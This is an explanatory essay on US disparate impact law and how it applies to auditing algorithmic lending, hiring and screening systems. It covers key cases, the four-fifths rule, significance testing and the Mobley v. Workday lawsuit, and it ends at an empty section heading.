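# Disparate impact and the proxy problem in auditing AI systems under US civil rights law

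## What US law means by discrimination, and how models make decisions

US civil rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination. One is treating people worse because of a trait such as race or sex. The other is using a rule that looks neutral but does unjustified harm to people who share the trait. A protected characteristic is a trait on which a statute forbids discrimination. The list varies by statute but commonly includes race, sex, religion, age and disability.

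*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that uses a statistical model to predict which applicants will default. The lender doesn't give the model anyone's race, but does give it data on where applicants shop, where they bank and which census tract they live in. All three help to predict default, partly because segregated housing, unequal inheritance and unequal access to mainstream credit have tied each of them to race. Suppose the lender approves 50% of its white applicants and 25% of its Black applicants. Is that discrimination?

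Outsiders rarely learn what causes racial gaps in algorithmic decisions. In 2021 the news outlet The Markup compared mortgage applicants who looked almost identical on paper except for their race. According to Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, lenders that used underwriting algorithms were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white ones, and 40% more likely to reject Latino applicants. Because the software was proprietary, the comparison could not establish what caused the gap.

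Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It requires intent or an explicit classification, but not hostility. It can be open, as when a landlord advertises that families with children need not apply, or covert, as when an employer accepts applications from everyone but hires only white people. On the facts given, the lender has done neither. That would change if the lender had picked census tracts as an input to keep Black applicants out. It might also change if the lender learned of the gap and carried on anyway, since Brookings suggests that a court can sometimes infer intent from that.

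Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a facially neutral practice, one that does not mention the protected characteristic. Some statutes make such harm unlawful unless the defendant can justify the practice. The lender's model fits this description, so the lender would have to justify using it. Predicting default is an obvious reason to use a model, and the two sides would probably argue over whether a different model could predict default as well with a smaller gap. By contrast, business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination under the current text of *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the main employment statute.

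Whether the lender broke the law depends largely on what it lends for. A mortgage company, a car-loan company and a state agency could use the same model and produce the same gap, yet be in three different legal positions. The reasons are mostly historical and start with Griggs v. Duke Power Co., a 1971 Supreme Court case about employment at a power station.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

The disparate impact doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). According to the opinion, Duke Power employed 95 people at the Dan River Steam Station, a generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, and 14 of them were Black. Until July 1965, the company openly restricted its Black workers to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments, which employed only white workers.

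In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for a first assignment to any department except Labor, and for a move from Coal Handling to the more desirable "inside" departments. When it dropped the open colour bar in 1965, it extended the diploma rule to anyone transferring out of Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees outside Labor to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests as well as the diploma. That September it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for an inside job by passing two commercial tests. The Wonderlic was meant to gauge general intelligence, and the Bennett covered mechanical comprehension. The company set the pass marks near the national median for high school graduates, so roughly half of all graduates would have failed.

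The Court's figures on whom these rules excluded came from outside the plant, where 14 people would have been a very small sample. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. For the tests, the Court used figures from a different case, in which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, had examined a set of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett. In that case, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 6% of Black candidates.

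FindLaw's text of the opinion contains fairly strong evidence that Duke Power did not need the rules. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, white employees without diplomas won promotion almost exactly in proportion to their numbers. Nobody at the company had seriously studied whether a diploma or a test score predicted performance. A vice president testified that the company had judged that the requirements would improve the overall quality of the workforce.

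The Court of Appeals found no discriminatory purpose behind the requirements and therefore no violation. Thirteen of the 14 Black employees took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled for them unanimously, with Justice Brennan taking no part. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Title VII forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer whose requirement excludes Black applicants must show that the requirement has a manifest relationship to the job. Good intent does not excuse tests that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and do not measure the ability to do the work. Duke Power had shown some good intent by paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. It also relied on Title VII's express permission for professionally developed ability tests, but the Court adopted the EEOC's reading that this permission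 covers only job-related tests.

Burger's opinion in *Griggs* also set limits. The Supreme Court held that Title VII does not guarantee anyone a job. It requires employers to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and it outlaws discriminatory preference for any group, "minority or majority". *Griggs* can therefore be cited both for the view that employers must attend to racial effects and for the view that they must not favour a race to even those effects out.

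In *Griggs*, the Court accepted the lower courts' finding of no racial purpose and ruled for the workers anyway. The decision can still be read as a way to catch hidden intent, because the company had an open colour bar and added new tests on the day the civil rights statute took effect. Whether the doctrine is about hidden intent matters for software, where there is often none to find. If disparate impact only exposes bad motives, the lender with the honest default model faces little risk of liability under it.

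### The Constitution and Test 21

In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court interpreted a statute. Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), it held that the Constitution does not contain the same rule.

In 1970 two Black police officers in Washington, DC sued city and federal officials over the police department's promotion policies. Two rejected Black applicants joined the suit to challenge the department's recruiting, and their part of the case reached the Supreme Court. Recruits had to score at least 40 out of 80 on Test 21, a written test of vocabulary, reading and comprehension that the federal government used for many kinds of job. Black applicants failed it four times as often as white applicants. The rejected applicants relied on the Constitution because Title VII did not yet cover such government jobs when the suit began, and nobody later amended the complaint to add a Title VII claim.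 The Court of Appeals applied the *Griggs* standard to their constitutional claim and ruled in their favour. Several other appeals courts had reasoned similarly.

The Supreme Court reversed. Equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that limits how government may classify people by race or sex, forbids purposeful discrimination. A law or test does not violate it merely because it burdens one race more than another. Justice Byron White gave two main reasons. First, white applicants who failed Test 21 could hardly have claimed a denial of equal protection, and he thought a Black applicant who failed it was in no better position, even if more Black applicants failed. Second, a constitutional ban on unjustified disparate impact would call into question a great many tax, welfare, licensing and public-service laws, because they burden the poor more than the rich and so burden the average Black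 citizen more than the average white one. He thought any such extension of the law should wait for legislation.

Unequal effects still count as evidence of discriminatory purpose. If a county's juries never include a Black citizen, that is hard to explain on nonracial grounds, and a court may infer purpose from the pattern. In the police case, other facts weighed against that inference. The department had been actively recruiting Black officers, 44% of its new recruits since August 1969 were Black, and a study had linked Test 21 to success in the training course.

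When a government agency uses a blind model, meaning one that does not receive the protected characteristic as an input, a racial gap in the results does not breach the Constitution unless somebody proves a discriminatory purpose. Banks and colleagues consider that proof daunting when the system is complex and opaque. Equal protection does not apply to private lenders because it binds only the government. Any protection people have against unintended disparities therefore comes from statutes.

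### Which statutes reach unintended disparities

Title VII provides the firmest legal basis for disparate impact claims because Congress responded to a Supreme Court decision that went against employees. According to Selmi (2012), *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) rewrote part of disparate impact law. The Court moved the burden of proof on business necessity, the defendant's justification that a practice serves a legitimate need, from the employer to the workers. In the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991), Congress found that *Wards Cove* had "weakened the scope and effectiveness" of civil rights protections and said it intended to codify the concepts of business necessity and job-relatedness from *Griggs*.

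Section 703(k) of Title VII now covers disparate impact. Once a worker demonstrates that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, the employer has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress told courts to apply the concept of an alternative employment practice as the law stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. To abolish the disparate impact rule, the Court would have to reinterpret the statute or hold it unconstitutional, because overruling *Griggs* alone would leave the statute in place.

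The Fair Housing Act of 1968 contains no such section, and its coverage of disparate impact rests on the Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas nonprofit complained that Texas was steering tax credits for low-income housing towards Black inner-city areas and away from white suburbs. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where less than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The justices had to decide whether the Act allowed claims based on effects.

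The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, rejecting Texas's argument that nobody acts "because of race" unless race is a reason for the action. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, concluded from earlier cases that an antidiscrimination statute covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and when that reading suits the statute's purpose. Title VII forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" them because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race. Kennedy thought the two phrases equivalent, and Title VII also contains the words "because of". He added that all nine appeals courts to consider the question had already read the housing statute this way when Congress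 amended it in 1988 and left the key wording alone. The Act also covers real-estate transactions such as mortgages, so it applies to the lender in the example if it makes home loans. Disparate-impact liability is less secure under the Act than under Title VII, because it rests on a judicial interpretation that won by one vote, and Kennedy has since retired.

Car loans fall under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and whether that Act provides for disparate impact liability is disputed. Brookings lists it among the statutes that do. Banks and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, concluded that it does not. The Act forbids creditors to discriminate on the basis of race and other traits, but it has no catch-all phrase about consequences like the one Kennedy relied on, which supports the sceptics. But the housing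 statute's section on real-estate transactions also uses the bare word "discriminate", and the Supreme Court pointed to an older case that had read the word to include disparate impact. The Court has not decided the question for credit.

Title VI of the 1964 Act covers anyone who takes federal money, which includes most schools, hospitals and police departments. For Title VI, disparate impact appears only in regulations that federal agencies issued under the statute. Lower courts had long assumed that private individuals could sue to enforce those regulations (Education Week, 2001), but in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case against Alabama's Department of Public Safety, five Supreme Court justices held that they could not, because Congress had never authorised such suits. That left enforcement to the government alone, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the disparate impact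 provision from its own Title VI regulations.

Age and disability discrimination have separate statutes. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) that the Age Discrimination in Employment Act covers disparate impact, but an employer avoids liability if the disparity comes from a reasonable factor other than age. The Americans with Disabilities Act also covers disparate impact, and Brookings gives the example of a company that takes job applications only through a website that blind applicants' screen-reading software cannot handle. Large areas, including health care, criminal justice and the sale of ordinary goods and services, have no freestanding federal disparate impact rule.

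In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the doctrine of disparate impact wherever possible, and as of December 2026 they have largely abandoned it. Disparate impact liability is still law, as Bains stresses in *When Machines Discriminate*, and private plaintiffs and some states continue to use it.

### How a model turns an application into a decision

The lender's model is a formula that software has fitted to training data, which here means records of earlier borrowers and what became of their loans. The facts recorded about each borrower, such as income, existing debts or census tract, are the features. The target is the outcome the lender wants to predict, here whether a borrower defaults. The software adjusts the formula until its outputs match the known outcomes in the training data about as closely as they can. The formula can then convert a new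 applicant's features into a score, such as a 7% chance of default. The lender picks a cutoff and approves everyone whose predicted risk falls below it.

The cutoff affects the size of a disparity and usually gets less attention than it deserves. In an invented example with 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, 500 white and 250 Black applicants score below 5%, and another 300 white and 350 Black applicants score between 5% and 10%. A lender with a 5% cutoff approves half of the white applicants and a quarter of the Black applicants, the same gap as in the opening example. Raising the cutoff to 10% increases the approval rates to 80% and 60%. The formula and the scores are unchanged, but Black applicants' approval rate has risen from half that of white applicants to three-quarters.

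The choice of training data also matters. Amazon trained a résumé screener on ten years of past applications, and the screener marked down résumés that mentioned a women's college or a women's sports team, reproducing the company's earlier preference for men. Choosing the wrong target to predict can do harm even when the predictions are good. Brookings describes hospital software from the company Optum that was supposed to find patients who would benefit from extra care, but used the cost of a patient's health care as a stand-in for illness. The software may have predicted costs well, but in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and fellow researchers found that it badly understated the needs of Black patients, whose care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients.

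Some newer systems replace the purpose-built formula with a large language model, the kind of general text-producing system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is not fitted to one employer's records or to one target. But an employer that asks it to rate applicants out of ten still receives a score and has to choose the minimum score for an interview.

Often one company, the vendor, builds the system and another organisation uses it. The vendor typically chooses the training data, the features and the target, while the organisation using the system typically sets the cutoff and holds the records of who applied and who was accepted. Each may lack the information to explain a disparity alone, and an injured applicant may not know which of them to sue. In one pending case over hiring software, the plaintiffs sued the vendor, Workday, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

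An audit tests whether a system's outcomes or behaviour differ across groups. An audit of outcomes runs the system on many people, or collects its past decisions, and compares the results. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this with three commercial tools that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found almost no errors for lighter-skinned men and error rates as high as 34% for darker-skinned women. An audit of behaviour changes only the signal of group membership. According to Brookings, researchers at Stanford Law School asked language models for advice about buying a used bicycle or car and varied the seller's name, and the models suggested offering more money when the name sounded white.

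The two methods can give different results for the same system. Changing only an applicant's race does not change the blind lending model's score, because race is not one of its features. But an auditor who compares approval rates by race will still find rates of 50% and 25%.

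## How a disparate impact claim is proved

Approval rates of 50% for one group and 25% for another are enough to start a disparate impact claim against a lender, but not to win it. Courts analyze these claims in a fixed series of steps. The steps are most developed under Title VII, so employment cases illustrate them best.

### The three steps under Title VII

The plaintiff must first identify "a particular employment practice" and prove that it has a disparate impact by race, sex or another characteristic that Title VII protects. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's needs with a smaller disparity, and the employer "refuses to adopt" it. At each step, the side with the burden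 of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

A dispute over drug tests in the Boston Police Department went through all three steps. From 1999, the department tested its officers' hair every year for cocaine and other drugs. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, reported that about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine over eight years, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of them officers the department had fired, sued and denied using cocaine. Their experts argued that melanin and some cosmetic treatments make Black people's hair more likely to absorb cocaine from the surroundings, and that the test could not distinguish this from drug use. The department's experts replied that urine and blood tests produce similar racial gaps.

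The Boston plaintiffs could easily name a particular practice because they were challenging a single test. Naming one is harder when an employer makes decisions in many ways at once. *Wards Cove*, the 1989 case that Congress partly overrode, concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery with mostly nonwhite workers in the cannery jobs and mostly white workers in the others. The Supreme Court held that the workers had to isolate the specific practices responsible for the gap, since an employer should not be liable for the many innocent causes of an unbalanced workforce. Congress left that part of the decision alone in 1991, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) points out. The requirement is also practical, because an employer cannot justify a practice that nobody has identified.

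Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, call this requirement the doctrine's "most persistent obstacle". Their main example is a 2011 case in which Wal-Mart had left decisions to individual managers' discretion. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not bring some 1.5 million claims together because they had not shown that the managers exercised that discretion in a common way.

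### Two ways to measure a disparity

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome. The impact ratio compares one group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the group selected most often}}$$

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the regulators' term for disparate impact. It comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC adopted jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice.

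The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not whether the gap could easily be luck. Two groups with equal chances of passing a test will rarely pass at exactly the same rate, just as two people who each toss a coin 20 times will rarely get the same number of heads. The usual check is a two-proportion significance test:

$$z = \frac{p_W - p_B}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_W}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

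Here $p_W$ and $p_B$ are the selection rates of white and Black applicants, $n_W$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator is the standard deviation of the gap between the two rates, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance if both groups were equally likely to be selected. So $z$ is the actual gap in standard deviations.

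Statisticians convert $z$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups really had the same chance. A $z$ of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 5%, and statisticians usually call a gap with a $z$ beyond 1.96 statistically significant. Most federal courts use the same threshold in disparate impact cases, according to the First Circuit. The Supreme Court was less precise in a 1977 jury selection case, saying that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

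Suppose that 800 white and 200 Black applicants take a hiring test, and that 400 of the white applicants and 60 of the Black applicants pass. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Overall, 460 of the 1,000 applicants passed, so $p$ is 0.46 and

$$z = \frac{0.50-0.30}{\sqrt{0.46 \times 0.54 \times \left(\frac{1}{800}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}} = \frac{0.20}{0.0394} \approx 5.1$$

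If the groups had equal chances, a gap this large would occur less than one time in a million. The table compares this employer with a much smaller one and a much larger one.

| Employer | White applicants passing | Black applicants passing | Impact ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Medium | 400 of 800 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 | 5.1 | Yes | Yes |
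| (b) Small | 8 of 16 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| (c) Large | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,800 of 10,000 (48%) | 0.96 | 2.8 | No | Yes |

The small employer has the same selection rates as the medium one, but its figures are weak evidence. If one more Black applicant had passed, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the employer would have satisfied the four-fifths rule. The formula is only approximate with 26 applicants, but an exact calculation gives a p-value of about 43%, which is also far from significant. At the large employer, the gap is only two percentage points. A gap that size would arise by chance about once in 200 times, so it is probably not luck, but it may be too small to support a lawsuit.

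### How courts choose between the measures

The EEOC's guidelines address both kinds of conflict. A ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, which probably excuses the small employer. The agencies may also look at results over a longer period, or at the same test's results elsewhere. A ratio above four-fifths may still count if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The large employer's position is unclear because the guidelines give no figure for practical significance.

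In court, the significance test usually matters more than the four-fifths rule. In 1985, the First Circuit refused to let a plaintiff rely on the four-fifths rule when the sample was small, as in case (b). A later case from Boston was a more extreme version of case (c). Almost everyone passed the hair test, so the Black pass rate was about 99% of the white pass rate, which satisfied the four-fifths rule. Yet over eight years the gap came to more than seven standard deviations. The trial court ruled for the city because it found the gap too small to matter in practice.

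The First Circuit reversed that ruling, and its criticisms of the four-fifths rule are persuasive. It imagined a police force that fires 90 of its 500 Black officers and none of its 1,200 white officers. If the selection rate means the share who keep their jobs, the rates are 82% and 100%, and the force satisfies the rule even though $z$, by the formula above, is about 15. If it means the share who are fired, then firing a single Black officer and nobody else would violate the rule. Giving a raise to 12 of the white officers (1%) and three of the Black officers (0.6%) would also violate the rule, though $z$ would be only about 0.8.

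The court took the worry about trivial gaps seriously, since even 50.1% tails is statistically significant in a million coin tosses. But it concluded that nobody had a workable definition of practical significance, and that the later steps serve much of the same purpose. If a practice serves no business need, there is little reason to keep it merely because it harms few people. If it does serve one, the plaintiff must prove that an alternative would have a smaller gap, which is hard when the gap is already small.

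Not all other appeals courts agree. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, found no disparate impact in a 1991 case where the gap was statistically significant but small. The large employer in case (c) might therefore have to justify its test in Boston but not in New York.

The formula also assumes that each result is independent of the others, but Boston tested many of the same officers year after year, and two positive tests from one officer are not two separate pieces of evidence about race. The city raised this objection too late and too vaguely for the court to decide it. The objection would probably have weakened the plaintiffs' evidence without destroying it, because the gap was statistically significant in at least three of the eight years taken individually.

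### Which people to compare

Both measures need a comparison pool, the people whose outcomes or numbers serve as the baseline. In a drug-testing case, the obvious pool is everyone who took the test. Hiring cases usually have several possible pools, and the choice among them can decide the result.

Suppose the medium employer in case (a) hires everyone who passes, so 60 of its 460 new workers, or 13%, are Black. Suppose also that the job requires a licence, which 500 of the white applicants and 80 of the Black applicants hold, that only licence-holders passed, and that 30% of all licence-holders in the local labour market are Black.

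| Comparison pool | Black share of the pool | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20% | A large gap: impact ratio 0.60, z about 5.1 |
| Applicants with a licence | 14% | Almost no gap: impact ratio 0.94, z about 1.0 |
| Licence-holders in the labour market | 30% | A very large gap: 138 Black hires expected, 60 made |

The right pool depends on what the plaintiff is challenging. If the plaintiff challenges the test and everyone accepts that the job needs a licence, the fair comparison is among licensed applicants, and this employer looks fine. If the plaintiff challenges the licence requirement, that comparison can't show the requirement's effect, because it leaves out the people the requirement excluded. In *Griggs*, a comparison restricted to high school graduates would have hidden the whole effect of Duke Power's diploma rule, and the Court used census figures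 for the state instead. The labour-market comparison matters most when the complaint is about recruiting. An employer that recruits by word of mouth may get few Black applicants even if it treats all applicants alike.

The makeup of the applicant pool can affect whether a gap in selection rates counts as adverse impact. According to the EEOC, a small gap may count if the employer's own conduct discouraged one group from applying. A large gap may not count if a special recruiting drive brought in minority or female candidates who differ from the usual applicants. Without this exception, an employer that recruits widely could look worse than one that does not.

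In *Wards Cove*, the appeals court used a poor pool when it compared the racial makeup of the company's cannery workers with that of its other workers. According to FindLaw's summary of the case, the trial court found that nonwhite workers were overrepresented in the cannery partly because the company filled many of those jobs through a predominantly nonwhite union. Hiring fewer people through the union would have narrowed the gap without opening any of the better jobs outside the cannery. The comparison also left out who had applied for those better jobs and who could do them.

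### Showing that a practice is job-related

Once the plaintiff has proved a disparity, the employer has to justify the practice. *Griggs* had required a manifest relationship to the job, and *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a Supreme Court case about employment tests, gave employers a way to check whether a practice meets that requirement. The First Circuit reads *Albemarle* and a later Supreme Court decision as requiring the employer to show that the practice aims to measure an important element of work behaviour and that its results are "predictive of or significantly correlated with" that element. Under this standard, Duke Power would have needed evidence that people who scored higher on the Wonderlic did better work.

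Gathering such evidence is called validation. The EEOC's guidelines, which follow the professional standards of psychologists, accept three kinds:

- **Criterion-related evidence** consists of data showing that scores predict or correlate with job performance. An employer might test 300 new warehouse workers, hire them whatever their scores, and check a year later whether the high scorers made fewer errors. The measure of performance, here the number of errors, is the criterion.
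- **Content evidence** shows that the test is a representative sample of the job. A typing test for typists is the standard example.
- **Construct evidence** shows that the test measures a broader characteristic, such as the ability to stay calm, and that the characteristic is important for success in the job.

*Albemarle*'s requirement of a correlation with work behaviour is closest to criterion-related evidence, which also fits statistical models best. A lender, for example, already checks its model's predictions against actual defaults. But the usefulness of a correlation depends on the quality of the criterion. If supervisors rate Black workers unfairly, a test that predicts those ratings will look valid.

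The guidelines require an employer to justify how it uses a test as well as the test itself. Evidence that justifies a pass mark may be too weak to justify ranking applicants, if ranking produces a larger disparity. A pass mark should normally match the standard of acceptable work. Employers should also keep records of their results by race and sex. If an employer has not, the agencies may infer adverse impact when it employs few members of a group. The validation rules apply only if there is adverse impact. If the hiring process as a whole shows none, the agencies will usually not examine its separate stages, but this enforcement policy does not bind private plaintiffs.

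Courts can be less demanding than the guidelines. Boston's case returned to the First Circuit two years later, and in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016) the court held that a reasonable jury would have to find the hair test job-related. Both sides agreed that police officers should abstain from drugs, and nobody had disputed the accuracy of the negative results, which made up more than 98% of the total. The court saw no need to consult the EEOC's technical guidance. A state commission had overturned most of the dismissals because a positive hair test was not reliable enough on its own to justify firing someone. The court found no contradiction, since a test can help an employer build a drug-free force while being unfair to a few individuals.

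That reasoning relies heavily on overall accuracy, which is easy to achieve when almost nobody uses cocaine. Clearing every officer without testing anyone would also have been right at least 98% of the time. The plaintiffs disputed the accuracy of the positive results, and the many correct negatives are weak evidence of that. The commission's finding supports the ruling better, because the commission accepted that the test could legitimately be used to narrow down which officers might be using drugs.

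The federal government now argues for an even easier standard. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, an employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are job-related. The opinion does not bind courts, and it is hard to reconcile with the result in *Griggs*. The EEOC has also proposed rescinding the guidelines. According to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), employers would lose a familiar framework, but plaintiffs could still bring claims and support them with the same statistics.

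### An alternative that the employer refuses

The Boston plaintiffs lost on job-relatedness but could still win. They proposed that the department keep the hair test for everyone, give a series of random urine tests to those who failed it, and discipline only the officers who then failed a urine test. The First Circuit held that a jury could find that this would have served the department equally well. The department already relied on urine tests to monitor suspended officers who had returned to work. The proposal would also have kept the hair test's main advantage, which was that it cleared nearly everyone cheaply and unintrusively.

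The plaintiffs also had to show that the disparity would shrink under their proposed alternative. In 2014 the same court had suggested that anyone who relies on a large statistical sample to prove a small disparity should generally have equally good statistics for the alternative. The city took this to mean that the plaintiffs needed a new study. The judges disagreed, because it is sometimes obvious that an alternative would reduce the disparity. If an employer picks workers by height and thereby excludes women, it doesn't take a study to show that a coin toss would exclude fewer of them. Likewise, if Black officers' hair produces more false positives, a second test that clears the false positives must reduce the gap.

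The law is unsettled on how good an alternative has to be. The Supreme Court has referred to a practice that "serves the employer's legitimate needs", which leaves room for one that is slightly worse or slightly more expensive. Under the EEOC's guidelines, which refer to procedures that are "substantially equally valid", the employer itself should look for alternatives as part of a validation study. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the plaintiff do the whole search and would require an alternative that is equally effective after counting its cost. Under that reading, a plaintiff loses whenever the cost or effectiveness of the alternative is reasonably debatable. The Boston plaintiffs might well have lost, because the First Circuit thought their proposal was a close call.

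### Housing and robust causality

Fair Housing Act cases follow a similar order. Under a 2013 rule from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the plaintiff must first prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

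The defence is broader than in employment, partly because there is no job performance to measure. In the Texas tax-credit case, the Supreme Court said that developers must have room to consider the market, and that officials may consider factors that are hard to quantify, such as historic architecture. A mortgage lender is closer to an employer, since it can test its model against actual defaults much as an employer tests an exam against actual work.

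The Texas decision also put more emphasis on causation. Justice Kennedy wrote that a "robust causality requirement" protects defendants from liability for racial disparities they did not create. The plaintiff must point to a policy that produced the statistical gap. Kennedy gave examples of claims that might fail. A developer's decision to put one building in one place may not be a policy. Many factors shape investment decisions, so it is hard to attribute a disparity to any one of them. And if federal law largely dictated how Texas awarded its tax credits, the state's own choices did not cause the disparity.

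*Wards Cove* had already required something similar under Title VII, but the word "robust" has mattered in housing cases. When the Texas case returned to the trial court, the judge dismissed it because the nonprofit had not shown that any state policy caused the disparity, according to the Texas Attorney General's Office, whose side won. The same nonprofit later sued Dallas-area landlords who would not accept tenants with federal housing vouchers. In *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, read the Supreme Court's language as stricter than HUD's rule and upheld the dismissal of that suit.

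The voucher case ended on the complaint alone. Plaintiffs normally get access to a defendant's internal records only after the court lets the complaint proceed, so a demanding causation test at that stage can require them to explain a disparity before they have seen the evidence they need. HUD's milder wording may not last, because in January 2026 the agency proposed removing its rule and leaving the test to the courts (HUD, 2026).

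### Does the threshold push employers towards quotas?

Critics of disparate impact have long argued that an employer who fears a lawsuit over its workforce statistics will hire to improve those statistics. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court warned that if raw workforce statistics were enough to bring an employer to court, many employers would see racial quotas as their only practicable option. The Office of Legal Counsel, making the same argument, contends that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and that an employer often cannot find out whether its own requirement does without analysing the results by race. An employer that finds a gap then faces an expensive validation study. The Office counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study.

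The medium employer in case (a) of the worked example could satisfy the four-fifths rule by passing 20 more Black applicants, which would raise their selection rate to 40% and the impact ratio to 0.80. This would cost far less than a validation study, but it would probably be disparate treatment if the employer chose the 20 because of their race. Title VII expressly does not require employers to give any group preferential treatment because of a statistical imbalance.

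Defenders reply that a disparity is only the first step in proving a claim. The Supreme Court has described the plaintiff's opening burden as "essentially a threshold showing". An employer can keep a sound test however large the disparity, unless the plaintiff finds a suitable alternative. Boston's hair test counted as job-related despite a disparity of seven standard deviations. In 2015 the Supreme Court observed that decades of disparate impact liability in housing had not had dire consequences. It added that San Francisco and other large cities, potential defendants themselves, had supported keeping that liability.

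The reply is correct about who should win in court but less convincing about incentives, because a lawsuit can burden even an employer that wins. The Boston plaintiffs filed their case in 2005, and it was still going at the end of 2016. How much pressure employers feel is an empirical question, but the Office of Legal Counsel relies mostly on legal reasoning and one prominent example, a fire department that threw out a promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. Its proposed presumption that common requirements are job-related would make a defence much cheaper and reduce the temptation to use quotas. But the same presumption would also have helped Duke Power defend its diploma rule and aptitude tests.

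## Applying the test to an AI system

Courts developed these steps for diplomas, exams and drug tests. A model that scores job applicants resembles an exam, since each applicant gets a score that can decide whether anyone reads the application. But a software company usually builds the model, thousands of employers may use it, and the applicants may never learn that it scored them. The leading case on how the law handles these differences is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in California in 2023 and has not reached trial.

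### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use screening software from Workday, which supplies human resources systems, and that they rejected him every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

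Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not adequately explain why Workday was legally responsible or which practice had caused a disparity. After he refiled with more detail, Lin dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination in July 2024, since a company can know its tool has unequal effects without intending them. She allowed his disparate impact claims about race, age and disability to proceed.

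At that stage a plaintiff needs only plausible allegations. Lin reasoned that rejecting one qualified man 100 times through the same screening system was like a single employer rejecting 100 similar applicants. The reply at 1:50 a.m. suggested that software had made the decision. Mobley also alleged that Workday's tools were trained on biased data, and that many of the jobs required assessments or personality tests that people with depression tend to do worse on.

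This is weak evidence of a disparity. If every application had a 3% chance of success, about one applicant in 20 would fail 100 times in a row through bad luck alone. Mobley's applications also all described the same career, so anything in it that put employers off could have hurt all of them. A quick rejection suggests that a computer applied a rule, but the rule might have been that the job required a licence. Lin's ruling is still sensible, because applicants can rarely get selection rates before a court lets their case proceed, but Mobley has yet to prove most of his case.

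### Suing the company that built the software

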